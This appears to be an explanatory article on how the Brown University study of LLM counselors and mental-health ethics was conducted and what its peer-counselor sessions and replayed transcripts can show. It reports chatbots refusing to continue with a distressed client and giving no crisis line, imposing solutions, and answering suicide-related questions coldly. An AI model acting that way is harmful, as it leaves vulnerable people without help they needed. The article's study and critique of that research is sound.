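# How the Brown University study of therapy chatbots and ethics was done, and what its method can show

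## What was the Brown study, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Brown University study of therapy chatbots examines how large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, behave when told to act as a counselor. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (the ethics paper, for short), an October 2025 conference paper by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, describes 15 ways these chatbots break the ethics standards that professional bodies set for human therapists. This is the paper that news sites covered in March 2026.

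People were already using chatbots this way. On Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented personas, one named Therapist presents itself as a licensed counselor, though a small notice at the bottom of the page says to treat everything it writes as fiction. According to the ethics paper, it has had more than 40 million conversations. The paper also mentions the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, which replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot and suspended it within days, after it had encouraged unhealthy eating.

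Earlier researchers had found that a model performs better clinically when its instructions come from an evidence-based therapy, meaning one backed by research. Iftikhar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model with such instructions also keeps to the ethics of the profession. Good technique doesn't guarantee ethical conduct, since a counselor can follow a treatment manual and still break off the conversation when a client mentions self-harm. The team asked which risks practitioners see while they build and evaluate these chatbots, and how those risks map onto established codes of conduct. Because they describe no comparison group of models running without therapy instructions, the study can show that problems remain under such instructions, but not how many the instructions prevent.

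The researchers call a model set up this way an "LLM counselor". They avoid the word "therapist" because they regard therapy as a licensed clinical practice that a chatbot does not perform.

The evidence came from two sets of chatbot sessions. Seven peer counselors, laypeople with training in basic counseling techniques, held 110 "self-counseling" sessions, acting as the client themselves, and discussed the chatbots' behavior in weekly meetings. Three licensed psychologists read 27 simulated sessions, which the researchers had made by feeding real clients' old messages to a model. The paper's abstract counts both sets together as 137 sessions, but the psychologists read only the 27 simulated ones.

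A companion paper, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), uses the 27 simulated sessions to compare the LLM counselor with the human counselors who held the original conversations. The first version, from September 2024 (the 2024 preprint), differs a good deal from the final one, from October 2026 (the comparison paper).

### Cognitive behavioral therapy and the system prompt

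Cognitive behavioral therapy, or CBT, is a structured treatment that helps people notice and revise unhelpful thoughts. It is based on the idea that what people think about an event shapes what they feel, which in turn shapes what they do. In this view, distress doesn't come from the event alone.

In a session of the kind used in the study, the counselor usually asks what happened, then what the client thought, then what they felt, and then what they did. For one client in the 2024 preprint, the event was a quarrel with their father about money. The client thought their father was too controlling, felt frustrated and annoyed, and then shouted, complained and didn't apologize. The peer counselor pointed out that the shouting led to a new thought, "I can't communicate normally with my family", then to regret, and then to behavior that hurt the relationship further.

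The last step is reappraisal. Counselor and client return to the thought and look for a "cognitive distortion", a recognizable error in thinking such as seeing everything in black and white. Then they replace the thought with a more helpful one. In good CBT, the counselor asks questions and the client finds the new thought. Much of what the practitioners later disliked about the chatbots was that the model did this step for the client.

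CBT was a convenient choice for testing a chatbot because its sessions follow a protocol, which a person can write down as instructions for a model to follow in text. This choice also limits the findings, because therapies that depend less on a fixed sequence might go better or worse with a chatbot, and the study did not test any.

The instructions go into a system prompt, which is text that a model receives before the conversation begins and that applies to every reply. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), the press release on the ethics paper, lead author Zainab Iftikhar explained that a prompt doesn't change the underlying model or add training data, but only steers how the model uses patterns it has already learned. Iftikhar gave the example of a user typing "Act as a cognitive behavioral therapist to help me reframe my thoughts." The prompts in the study were far longer. The one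 used for the simulated sessions took the model through a CBT session in phases. The team that ran the counseling platform wrote it from the same manual they used to train their human volunteers.

The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, in which developers change the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Iftikhar and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because most people who want personal therapy from an LLM simply prompt a public one. According to Brown University, many commercial mental health chatbots are also general models with an added prompt, so the study has some relevance to those products too. It is less relevant to products that developers have trained specially for therapy.

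### Peer counselors, licensed psychologists and "practitioner-informed"

The peer counselors came from Cheeseburger Therapy, an online platform where volunteers support strangers by text chat in single sessions of an hour or more. They take online modules on active listening, restating what the client has said, and the CBT sequence. The training takes 15 to 20 hours according to the 2024 preprint, and 25 to 40 according to the comparison paper.

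A licensed psychologist in the United States normally has a doctorate and a long period of supervised practice. Therapists must hold credentials valid in their own state and, for remote care, in the client's state too, and a professional board can take their license away. Iftikhar and colleagues note that state rules can require accredited practitioners to assess the risk of suicide, recognize addiction, and identify and report signs of abuse, among other things. Peer counselors have no comparable preparation. According to the comparison paper, those in the original human sessions carried on through crises beyond their training when they should have referred the client to a professional.

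The term "practitioner-informed" in the ethics paper's subtitle refers to three clinicians and seven trained volunteers, all of whom the researchers count as "mental health practitioners". The researchers built the list of violations by collecting comments from people who do counseling, grouping them, and matching the groups to professional standards. They did not start with a checklist and score transcripts against it.

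Iftikhar and colleagues also took no part in writing the prompts. They describe their role in the peer counselors' work as ethnographic, meaning that they observed and recorded a group at work over a long period without giving it advice. Clients did not judge the chatbots, and the researchers say that later work should include patients.

In the paper, quotations labeled P1 to P3 come from the psychologists, and those labeled P4 to P10 come from the peer counselors. The labels are worth checking because a remark that the press attributes to "experts" may come from either group.

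### The APA Ethics Code

Several American bodies publish ethics codes for people who provide therapy, including the American Counseling Association and the National Association of Social Workers. The codes largely agree. The Brown researchers relied mostly on the American Psychological Association (APA)'s *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017).

The code has two layers. The upper one consists of five general principles:

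- beneficence and nonmaleficence (do good and avoid harm)
- fidelity and responsibility (earn trust and answer for one's conduct)
- integrity (be accurate and honest)
- justice (give everyone fair access and equal quality)
- respect for people's rights and dignity, which includes privacy, self-determination and attention to cultural differences

These are aspirational. They describe what a psychologist should aim at, and the code states that they should not form the basis for sanctions.

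The ethical standards below them are enforceable. They are grouped into ten numbered sections, and each standard's number begins with its section's number. Standard 2.01, "Boundaries of Competence", is the first rule in section 2, which covers competence. Much of the code covers matters that would rarely come up in a counseling transcript, such as fees, advertising, teaching and research. A member who breaks a standard can lose APA membership. State psychology boards and other bodies can impose their own penalties, up to loss of the license.

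Many of the standards contain words like "reasonable", and the code defines that word as the prevailing professional judgment of psychologists in similar circumstances. Deciding whether a reply breaks a standard therefore usually requires judgment from someone who knows the profession. That is a good reason to have psychologists in the study, but it also means that two competent psychologists can read the same reply differently.

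The APA code applies only to psychologists, and only in their professional roles. Neither a language model nor a volunteer peer counselor is a psychologist. Strictly speaking, a chatbot therefore cannot violate the code, and the ethics paper's "violation" makes most sense as shorthand for conduct that would breach a standard if a psychologist did it. The researchers acknowledge this gap and treat it as part of the problem. Iftikhar told Brown University that human therapists can fail in the same ways, but that they answer to governing boards and can be liable for malpractice, while no established regulatory framework covers LLM counselors.

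APA is now rewriting the code. A notice from APA (2025) counted more than 2,650 comments on a public draft, and the program for the association's August 2026 convention, *APA's Ethics Committee Presents*, still listed a session on the revision. The relationship between the principles and the standards is one of the points under discussion. Knapp (2026), in *The relationship of foundational ethical principles to enforceable standards*, argued that the standards should derive from the principles. APA's draft keeps the rule that only the standards provide a basis for enforcement. The Brown researchers used the 2017 version, and the standard numbers they cite refer to it.

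### Why no live clients took part

The researchers chose not to give the chatbots real clients, the obvious way to test a counselor, because an untested chatbot might harm people already in distress. The 2024 preprint calls this an intentional trade-off and cites as a cautionary case a digital mental health company whose founders used LLMs in their service without clearly telling users. The founders held that the test was exempt from informed consent rules, and medical and technology experts criticized them for it.

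The researchers used conversations that had already taken place. Some of the platform's clients had agreed in writing, after their sessions ended, to let the platform publish the anonymized text. A model could then answer those clients' messages without any client seeing the answers. Only the seven peer counselors chatted live with the models, and they knew what they were testing and had some training in spotting bad counseling. The researchers consulted an Institutional Review Board, which checks research for risks to participants, and then classed the project as research not involving human subjects.

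One simulated session shows why the precaution mattered. A client wrote of depression, loneliness and rejection, and the model declined to continue and gave no crisis line. One psychologist called this absolutely unethical and said it could have done more harm in a real setting. Iftikhar and colleagues point out in the comparison paper that no real user received that reply.

This safety limited the evidence the study could collect. A psychologist can read a transcript and judge whether a professional should have written what the model wrote. But the study could not observe whether a client would have felt worse, ignored the response or closed the window.

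### Authors and publication history

The ethics paper has five authors. Iftikhar, who led the work, was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brown. Amy Xiao, Jeff Huang and Harini Suresh are also from Brown's computer science department. Sean Ransom supplied the expertise in clinical psychology. He is affiliated with the psychiatry department at LSU Health Sciences Center and with a CBT practice in New Orleans. Iftikhar, Xiao, Ransom and Huang had also written the 2024 preprint.

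The news came long after the research. The peer counselors' work ran from May 2023 to October 2024. The preprint came out in September 2024, shortly before that work ended, and already contained psychologists' ratings of the simulated sessions. The paper by Iftikhar and colleagues appeared in the conference proceedings on October 15, 2025. Brown issued its press release on October 21, and the conference presentation was the next day.

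Wide coverage began only in March 2026. HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026), a wire story that medical practices reprinted on their own sites, called the research "a new study" on March 3, when the last of the peer counselors' chats were almost a year and a half old. OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Counseling Pose Ethical and Safety Risks* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classed the matter as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. That classification is fair, since the study had no live clients.

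The comparison paper followed in October 2026, too late for the news stories. The ethics paper describes how the simulated sessions were made in a single paragraph and names the platform only indirectly, in its acknowledgments. The two versions of the companion work describe the platform, the training manual, the prompt and the psychologists' task at much greater length. They also show how human peer counselors handled the same clients, which the ethics paper leaves out. The comparison paper also acknowledges that the peer counselors helped write the prompts whose results they then judged.

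The accounts of the study differ in places. The preprint reports two psychologists, while the later papers report three. The preprint also includes numerical ratings that the final version leaves out.

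## How did the seven peer counselors test the chatbots?

The peer counselors tested the chatbots by talking to a model about problems from their own lives, discussing the sessions at their weekly meetings, changing the model's instructions and repeating the process.

### The platform and its helpers

Cheeseburger Therapy has been running since 2017. Dixon (2018) described it in a talk as "a casual online community for talking through troubling situations", where members could chat anonymously with a trained helper or train to help others.

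Three of the ethics paper's authors had already published research on the platform. *Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support* (Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform encourages clients to pay their helper $25 after a session if they feel it helped. The platform's staff includes a licensed family therapist, designers and software engineers.

Volunteers finish their training with practice sessions in which one trainee acts as the helper and another as the client. Syed and colleagues note that the platform encourages the "client" to bring a situation that really troubles them instead of playing a role. Afterwards both can fill in a feedback form. The peer counselors therefore already knew how to talk about a real problem and judge the help they got. They later tested the chatbots in similar self-counseling sessions, with a model in place of the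 other trainee.

### What the researchers observed

The researchers used ethnography, a method from anthropology in which observers follow a group's ordinary work and try to understand events as its members do. Ethnographers don't usually start from a fixed score sheet, so they can notice problems that nobody had thought to ask about. But the method has no control group and isn't suited to measuring how often something happens. The results also depend a good deal on who was watching and what they chose to write down.

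The counselors started experimenting after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They wanted to find out whether a language model could lead a CBT session as a human helper does. The record of ethical problems came from their attempt to build something that worked.

The observation ran from May 18, 2023 to October 12, 2024. Iftikhar and colleagues call this 18 months in the ethics paper, though it is closer to 17. In that time the counselors held 60 group discussions about their 110 self-counseling sessions. Iftikhar attended 18 of the discussions, about one a month, and reviewed recordings of the rest. (A draft of the comparison paper has slightly lower figures for the same dates: 109 sessions and 52 discussions, of which Iftikhar attended 12.)

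The researchers call the discussions focus groups. A researcher usually convenes a focus group and leads it through prepared questions, but these were the counselors' own working meetings. This gave the researchers less opportunity to steer what people said. It also meant that nobody was there to make sure that the group covered the same topics each time, or that a counselor who had noticed nothing wrong said so.

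The researchers did not work on the prompts, and Iftikhar and colleagues write in the comparison paper that the research team and the platform's team had no members in common. However, by the time of the ethics paper, the researchers had collaborated with the platform for four years. Ethnographers often need a relationship like this to get access, but it may also have made the researchers more inclined to see the chatbots as the counselors did.

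### From prompt to session to meeting

The counselors wrote their first system prompt for GPT-3.0, an early OpenAI model, and later moved to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After a self-counseling session, the group met on Zoom and compared the model's behavior with their training manual's guidelines for human helpers. They also discussed any output that seemed harmful, inaccurate or unethical. They then edited the prompt and tested the new version in further sessions.

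Iftikhar and colleagues illustrate the cycle with the client's values, meaning what matters most to that person. If the counselors found that the model didn't ask about values, they would add an explicit instruction to ask. One counselor, P6, explained that a human counselor starts by finding out what is going on in the client's life and what the client is trying to move towards. P6 said the session with the model "was shallow because it didn't explore what truly matters".

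Adding an instruction can make a chatbot ask the question without making it use the answer well. One of the psychologists read a session made with the final prompt and still complained that one reply had nothing to do with the client's culture, religion or values.

The counselors debated whether to give the chatbot a persona and decided against it. According to the comparison paper, they wanted to understand which parts of a human counselor's work a model could not replicate, and which parts would be unethical to automate.

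The process ended when the group settled on a version, for GPT-4, that they "collectively deemed safe and consistent with CBT principles".

### The discussions are the data

Iftikhar and colleagues drew their evidence from the 60 discussions. They did not analyze the transcripts of the 110 self-counseling sessions, which remain private. That is understandable, since the counselors were writing about their own troubles, but it means the study relies on the counselors' accounts of what the chatbots wrote in those sessions rather than a direct record.

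The difference matters for a remark like P7's, that the chatbot "said my own actions are a contributing factor to my mental health issues". The researchers classified this as gaslighting. It could well have been cruel to someone in distress, but CBT also teaches that behavior can keep distress going. A reader would need the transcript to see whether the chatbot had blamed P7 or had made a standard CBT point clumsily. Without it, the reader has to rely on P7's interpretation and on the researchers' reading of P7.

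The discussions also can't show how common a problem was. The counselors met to find out what needed fixing, so they were bound to spend much of the time on faults. They sometimes praised the model too. P9 thought it did well at validating the client and listening actively while reframing negative thoughts. But a fault that came up in three meetings might have occurred in three sessions or in thirty. The total of 110 sessions is therefore a measure of how much experience the counselors had with the chatbots, and can't be used to calculate the percentage of sessions that had a given fault.

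For these sessions, the peer counselors provided the "expert evaluation" mentioned in the ethics paper's abstract, judging sessions that they or their colleagues had held. News accounts have sometimes credited this evaluation to the psychologists. UF Health's *AI therapists pose ethical risks* tells listeners that the peer counselors used conversations from human sessions to receive "self-therapy", and that psychologists then analyzed the transcripts. Those conversations were used for the psychologists' sessions, not the counselors'.

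Iftikhar and colleagues write that recordings of the meetings and all the prompt revisions are publicly available through the platform. In principle, someone could use them to trace a remark to a particular meeting and see which prompt the group was using. This isn't easy because the published quotations have a counselor's label but no date, model or prompt version.

### Seven models, tested for unequal times

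The ethics paper lists seven models. Their release dates limit how long the counselors can have worked with each of them before October 12, 2024:

| Model | Developer | Released | Longest possible testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.0 | OpenAI | June 2020 | the whole period |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | the whole period |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | the whole period |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | March 4, 2024 | about 7 months |
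| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | March 13, 2024 | 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 23, 2024 | under 12 weeks |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | September 25, 2024 | 17 days |

With one meeting a week, the counselors could have discussed Llama 3.2 in at most three meetings. Iftikhar and colleagues don't report how many sessions the counselors held with each model, so the real numbers could be much lower. Most of the testing was probably on OpenAI's models. In the comparison paper, Iftikhar and colleagues mention only those models when they describe how the prompt developed, and they mention Claude and Llama later, among the models the counselors discussed.

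The ethics paper's introduction claims that the 15 risks "persist across LLM architectures and prompt strategies". Supporting this would require showing each risk in several models under comparable prompts. The paper lists the models, but most of the remarks it reports don't identify which one the speaker had used. The prompt was also changing while the models changed, so a complaint from the summer of 2023 might concern an early prompt on a weak model, and the group might have fixed the problem a month later. The claim may still be true, and some of the faults, such as overlong replies, are familiar from other work on chatbots. But readers can't check the claim from the published evidence on the self-counseling sessions, even for these seven models, let alone for newer ones.

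### How much weight the counselors' judgment can bear

The main strength of this part of the study is how much time the counselors spent with the chatbots. If the seven counselors shared the sessions equally, each held about 16, and they heard about the others' sessions nearly every week. They could see whether a fault came back after they had tried to remove it, while someone who tries a chatbot once can't tell a recurring fault from a one-off.

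The counselors could also respond to the model, which nobody can do with a finished transcript. P5 reported that messages describing a woman as the perpetrator of harm often triggered a warning about the terms of use, while the session continued normally when P5 made the perpetrator a man. This was a sensible informal experiment, but it would be stronger if the paper said how many times P5 tried each version, because models and filters can respond differently to the same message. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the platform's moderation caused the warnings.

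Using real problems also helped. Iftikhar and colleagues criticize studies in which researchers pose as clients, because the researcher then decides in advance what the client thinks. In one such study, the researchers assumed that a Pakistani living in the United States would struggle to communicate with their family. Counselors discussing their own lives don't need to make such assumptions, and they know better than any outside reader whether the model has correctly identified what was bothering them.

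However, the counselors probably limited what they told the chatbots. They discussed the sessions with colleagues in meetings whose recordings went on a public website, so they may have kept their worst troubles to themselves. They may have raised the most dangerous topics as tests. Iftikhar and colleagues write that the peers "asked difficult questions about sensitive topics like suicidal thoughts" and found the replies cold and sometimes dismissive, which sounds more like probing than like someone in crisis looking for help.

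The counselors' training made them better at spotting poor technique, but it also made them unusual clients. P5 said the model made quite a few mistakes, but added, "I am knowledgeable enough to redirect it in the right direction". An ordinary user might not notice the mistakes or know how to respond to them. The sessions may therefore have gone better than they would for the public, even though the counselors judged them more strictly.

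The same people built the prompt and judged it, and the effect of this is harder to assess. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge in the comparison paper that this dual role may have introduced bias. They also see a possible conflict of interest, given wider worries about what AI will do to human roles in care work. Helpers on this platform receive the fees that clients pay, so a counselor who expects to compete with the chatbot has a reason to judge it harshly. Science Near Me's *Cheeseburger Therapy*, an undated listing in a directory of research projects open to the public, offers visitors a chat with "a trained peer or our trained AI" and announces a tournament to find out whether AI can provide therapy as effectively as humans.

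The counselors may also have been biased in the chatbots' favor. People who have spent months improving a prompt usually want it to succeed, and a platform that offers its own AI has an interest in a good result. The group's final verdict suggests this kind of bias. The counselors had seen models handle crises badly, yet they approved as safe a prompt that later produced the session in which the model turned away a distressed client without giving a crisis line. Perhaps none of them had tested that situation with the final version, or perhaps they thought a refusal was the safe response.

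The counselors also knew that they were talking to a machine. This matters little for a complaint about long replies, which anyone can check by looking at the text. It matters a great deal for complaints about empathy. One counselor granted that a human therapist can use phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that" successfully, but said that when AI does it, "It's humanizing an experience that is not human." That is an objection to a machine using the words at all, and nobody could make it without knowing who, or what, had written them. (The ethics paper attributes the remark to P9, and the comparison paper attributes it to P5.)

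The seven counselors had learned CBT from the same manual and discussed the sessions every week, so their judgments were not independent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who had never met.

To address the problem of the dual role, the researchers brought in the licensed psychologists, who had no part in writing or testing the prompt. Iftikhar and colleagues say that this "partially" mitigates the bias, which seems right. It works well where both groups noticed the same thing. The peer counselor P6 complained that the model "speeds through the method without any back-and-forth", and the psychologist P1 independently found that the sessions resembled lectures. But the psychologists read different sessions, all made with one prompt on one model. They could not confirm what P5 saw when the perpetrator's gender changed, or a report that a message about a minority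 religion's ritual had set off an automatic warning, so the only evidence for those findings comes from the peer counselors.

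## How were the 27 sessions that the psychologists read produced?

To make the simulated sessions, the researchers kept the clients' side of 27 old conversations and had GPT-4 write the counselor's side afresh.

### The source conversations

According to the ethics paper, each of the original conversations lasted 60 to 120 minutes and included small talk as well as counseling. The sample entries that Iftikhar and colleagues print from their dataset are dated February and April 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

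The platform told clients that sharing was voluntary, and the human counselors agreed to publication too. Asking clients only after the session is fairer to them, because they know what they are releasing. But it probably also favors sessions that went well, since someone who left upset or regretted what they had disclosed has little reason to agree. The human counselors may therefore look better in this sample than they usually are. The clients' problems may also be milder than average, although they include self-harm, drug use and signs of depression.

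The 27 sessions are a subset of the published ones, and the ethics paper gives no rule for choosing them. The researchers may have preferred sessions that followed the CBT sequence closely, because those would have been the easiest to replay.

### From transcript to simulated session

The procedure, which the researchers carried out by hand, went roughly like this:

1. Two authors separately read the original sessions and marked the client's key messages. These were the ones that gave the triggering event, the client's thoughts, feelings and behavior, and any other struggle the client mentioned.
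2. They gave GPT-4 the system prompt that the peer counselors had written, and entered the client's first message.
3. They recorded the model's reply, then looked in the original transcript for the client message that answered it, and entered that next.
4. They left out client messages that answered a question the model had never asked.
5. When a session was complete, the authors checked each other's work against the original.

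Iftikhar and colleagues give the example of a client deciding about a new job. The model asked how the client felt when they thought the job would disrupt their plans for a family. The researchers then entered the client's original answer, which began "i feel worried and stressed for the future". The answer fits the question because CBT follows a set sequence. In a therapy with a looser structure, the client's next message often would not have made sense as a reply to the model.

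The 2024 preprint also describes small edits to the clients' messages. Such edits are hard to avoid when someone joins two halves of different conversations, but they mean that the client's side is not quite verbatim.

The authors recognized that knowing what they were trying to find out could bias their choices. A draft of the comparison paper says that, as a further check, the peer counselors read the simulated sessions to confirm that they reflected the clients' real situations. This was a sensible way to check whether the client's story had been preserved, but it couldn't show whether the model had received enough of that story to do a good job.

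The ethics paper has a shorter account, which could be read as describing a different procedure. It says that the researchers divided each dialogue into segments of several turns and gave the model the client's last message in each segment as input. The paper also criticizes LLM counselors for failing to remember thoughts that a user disclosed early in a session. That criticism would be unfair if GPT-4 had received only the last message, without what the client had said before.

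The longer account makes this reading unlikely. In the job example, the model's question quotes a thought back to the client, and the draft describes the model as "having the entire context". GPT-4 was probably given the whole simulated conversation, so the forgetting counts against it.

Each original conversation was the basis for one simulated session. More runs with the same clients would have helped to distinguish regular faults from accidents. In the study's best-known example, GPT-4 turned away a distressed client, but a single run can't show whether it would usually have done so.

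### The new father's panic attack

One client came to the platform after a panic attack. The dataset's notes on what appears to be the same session record his thoughts that he was not doing enough and might lose confidence in his ability to be there for his daughter. He felt stressed, anxious and unmotivated, and was avoiding looking after her.

The human counselor asked about his history to find out whether the attacks were frequent or recent. The counselor worked out from his answers that he had just become a father and felt pressured by his culture's expectations of fathers. The counselor could then adapt the CBT exercise to those expectations.

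In the simulated version, the client's messages mentioned both the panic attack and the child. GPT-4 didn't ask whether the child was new or what the client's family expected of him. Because it didn't ask, the researchers' procedure left his answers out of the session, and the model never received them.

Iftikhar and colleagues treat this as the model's failure to distinguish important disclosures from trivial ones. The missed question is certainly the model's error, since it had the two facts and a human with the same two facts followed them up. But the generic advice that came later followed from the same missed question, so it isn't separate evidence of poor understanding. A psychologist reading to the end of the transcript could easily count that one mistake several times. A live client might also have brought up the new baby without being asked.

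Other complaints can't be explained by missing context. In a session shown in the ethics paper, a client said that they came from the Global South, had disobeyed some rules, and felt sad to see how much this hurt their mother. The model replied with general remarks about self-worth, even though the client's message included the cultural context.

### Why the researchers did not invent the clients

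Other researchers had tested chatbots with invented clients. Some wrote short fictional cases, called vignettes, or played the client themselves. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch et al., 2025) used vignettes about couples therapy. Iftikhar and colleagues call the thoughts in such cases "merely broad trends, not personal truths".

A second language model can also play the client, working from a real patient's transcript, as in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu and colleagues, 2024). That model may invent details or introduce its own biases, so the chatbot being tested may be responding to a client who differs from the real patient.

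The Brown researchers also wanted to avoid judging single replies. They cite Ayers and colleagues (2023), who compared chatbot and physician answers to 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum and found that health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6 percent of cases. A single answer can't show whether a counselor rushes, or comes back to something the client said half an hour earlier.

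The replay produces whole sessions about real problems. It also gives the human and the model the same 27 clients, so neither had easier clients than the other. If each had been assigned different clients, researchers would need far more than 27 sessions to be reasonably sure of that.

However, unlike the replayed clients, invented and AI-played ones can answer a new question, object to a bad reply or leave. Some later tests of chatbots depend on this.

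### A client who cannot react

In a simulated session, everything the client could say was already in the transcript before the model wrote anything. The client therefore carries on after a hurtful reply as though it weren't hurtful, and has no answer to an excellent question that the human counselor never asked.

Iftikhar and colleagues concede that the simulated sessions "could not capture interactional dynamics" of the kind that develop in a live conversation. In the draft, though, they describe the comparison as controlled, with identical client messages on both sides and only the counselor's messages differing. That description is too strong, because the researchers selected, dropped and lightly edited the client's messages to fit the model's side of the conversation.

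The fixed client probably causes the most trouble at the end of a session, when counselor and client look for the distortion in a thought and replace the thought. One client thought, "I will never be enough to find love". The human counselor and the client labeled this black-and-white thinking and replaced it with a thought about being worthy of love. GPT-4 labeled it blaming instead, and its session ended with the thought that past relationships don't determine the client's self-worth.

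Once the model had chosen its own label, the client's remaining messages were answers to someone else's questions about a different distortion. The model could continue with answers that didn't quite fit, or it could supply the new thought itself. The psychologists criticized supplying the thought as imposing solutions. The model may well supply the thought with live clients too, but it is more likely to when the client has no suitable answer to give.

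There is a similar complication in the session where the draft describes GPT-4 as repeatedly dismissing a client's pleas for help with identical responses. The first refusal came entirely from the model, but the repetition is partly a result of the procedure. The real client had kept writing because a human was still listening, and the researchers kept entering those messages after the model had refused. A live client might have asked whom to call and perhaps received a number, or might have closed the window after the first refusal, which could have been worse.

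The psychologists' predictions about harm need the same care. Another client believed that her father wished she had never been born, and the psychologist P3 wrote that the counselor "made things worse" by supporting such thoughts. What the client wrote next was a response to a human, not to this counselor, so nobody could have seen her get worse, and P3 was giving a professional opinion about what such a reply would do.

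### Did the model lecture, or did the replay make it look that way?

One of Iftikhar and colleagues' main complaints is that LLM counselors leave the client too little room, with overlong replies and "low turn-taking". P1 compared the sessions to lectures and complained that the chatbot "has the mic for so much of the time".

The 2024 preprint gives the number of counselor messages and their average length, from which the other figures in this table follow:

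| | Human counselors | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,403 | 1,145 |
| Average words per message | 25.7 | 52.0 |
| Total words | about 62,000 | about 60,000 |
| Messages per session | about 89 | about 42 |
| Words per session | about 2,290 | about 2,210 |

The human counselors wrote slightly more in total than the model did, but the model sent half as many messages, each about twice as long.

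Some of that difference arises because people often send several short chat messages in a row. The human counselors wrote things like "ooof" and "Oh wow...3 years" to show that they were listening, and each of these may count as a message. A model of this kind writes one reply to each input, so it can't interject while the client is still explaining.

The model replied once to each client message, so the number of turns it took depended on how many messages the researchers entered. They kept the key messages and left out those that no longer fitted, which gave the model fewer turns. Low turn-taking, in the sense of few exchanges, is therefore partly a result of the replay. Real users would decide for themselves how often to write.

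The cuts may also have changed the balance between the two speakers. If the client loses messages and the counselor's total stays the same, the counselor's share of the conversation goes up. The size of this effect can't be worked out from the preprint's figures for counselor messages, because that would require counting the client's words in both versions of each session.

The length of the replies is more clearly due to the model, or to the model and its prompt together. But the average of 52 words is only three or four sentences, which is hardly a lecture. Some replies may have been much longer, and a block of explanation can feel long even when a human would have used as many words across four separate messages.

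The complaint is most convincing when it is about what the replies contained. P1 also objected that the model "imposed solutions without asking for additional context", and a reader can check this in a transcript without knowing how a client would have responded. The peer counselors noticed the same tendency in their live sessions, where they could write whatever they liked. P4 said the model left less space for clients to reflect or find their own solutions, and P5 said it tended to give advice "when advice wasn't even needed". According to the draft, the user had to interrupt the model to give feedback. This must have come from live sessions, because a client in a replay can't interrupt.

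There is therefore fairly good evidence, from both sets of sessions, that the model explains and advises too readily. The evidence that it took too few turns is much weaker.

Iftikhar and colleagues defend the method by saying that they are judging the counselor's moves rather than the interaction between counselor and client. This is a good answer for some of the findings, such as refusing help without giving a crisis line or telling a client what to think instead of asking. But turn-taking, collaboration and rapport depend on what both participants do together, so a transcript in which one couldn't respond to the other is poor evidence about them.

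### Which version of the prompt did GPT-4 receive?

The dates in the published accounts conflict. Iftikhar and colleagues say they used the final version of the prompt for the simulated sessions. But the preprint, which already included 27 such sessions, came out in September 2024, the month before the counselors' testing ended.

It seems unlikely that the researchers made the sessions again later with a newer prompt, since the ethics paper refers readers to the 2024 work for the dataset of simulated sessions and evaluations, as though nothing had replaced it. More likely, the counselors had settled on the prompt by the summer of 2024 and then continued their meetings. The draft gives this some support, since it mentions a "year-long evaluation" before the group chose its final version. A year from May 2023 would end in May 2024, in time for the preprint. However, the same passage describes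 all the sessions and meetings up to October as part of that evaluation.

The psychologists' comments on the transcripts are valid whichever prompt produced them. But the dates matter for the claim that these faults remained after 110 self-counseling sessions and 60 discussions were used to improve the prompt. If the prompt was finished by the summer, the later sessions and discussions could not have improved it. Nor could any of the counselors' work with Llama 3.2, which Meta released after the preprint appeared.

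### The public dataset

Iftikhar and colleagues have made the simulated sessions public in a repository called human-llm-cbt-evals on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The ethics paper lists the repository's contents as the anonymized transcripts and the psychologists' evaluations. The draft of the comparison paper also lists the original human sessions.

Each message has a session number, a time and a label showing whether the client or the counselor wrote it. Notes on each session list the event, the thoughts, feelings and behavior, the distortion and the new thought. The comparison paper lists the psychologists' written feedback but omits the numerical scores that the draft's description included.

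A reader with both versions of a session can compare the client's messages and see which ones the researchers dropped or changed. A short program can calculate the client's share of the words. Another team could also give the same client messages to GPT-4 several times, or to a newer model, and see which faults recur. They would need the exact prompt as well as the transcripts, and the client still couldn't answer any new question the model asked.

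## How did the psychologists judge the sessions, and did they agree?

Three licensed psychologists read the simulated sessions and the original human ones, without labels, and judged how well each counselor did. They agreed about some of the model's worst failures. But the only published scores come from two psychologists, who reached opposite conclusions about whether the human or the model was the better counselor.

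### Recruitment and the reading task

Iftikhar and colleagues recruited licensed psychologists with CBT experience by snowball sampling, in which people already involved in a study suggest others. This is a practical way to find specialists willing to read many transcripts, but it tends to bring in people who know each other and may think alike. The 2024 preprint had two raters from the same office, and the later papers had three who all lived in one country.

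Each psychologist received 54 transcripts, 27 from human counselors and 27 from GPT-4, and worked alone so that they wouldn't influence one another. For every session they filled in a rating scale and wrote comments. After reading both versions of a client's session, they completed a survey comparing the two counselors. An interview about their impressions followed, lasting 30 minutes according to the later papers and 20 according to the preprint.

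The counselors' messages alone come to about 122,000 words, so tiredness may have affected some of the ratings. The psychologists also read about every client twice, once in each version. By the second reading, they already knew the client's story and could notice what the counselor had failed to ask. This could have favored either version, depending on which they read first.

The comment form had four questions, and the psychologists could answer whichever interested them. The questions covered what seemed different from a human's approach, what the counselor did that had the most impact, what the counselor could have done better, and how the session differed from CBT in the psychologist's own practice. A psychologist who didn't mention a fault may have chosen to write about something else, so counting the comments that mention a fault doesn't show how many psychologists noticed it.

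None of the questions mentions ethics, although the ethics paper describes the psychologists as evaluating the sessions for ethical violations and therapeutic harm. They may have received other instructions, or the subject may have come up in the interviews. If they raised ethical problems without being asked, those remarks are more convincing, because nobody was encouraging them to find violations. But in that case they could also have left other violations unmentioned.

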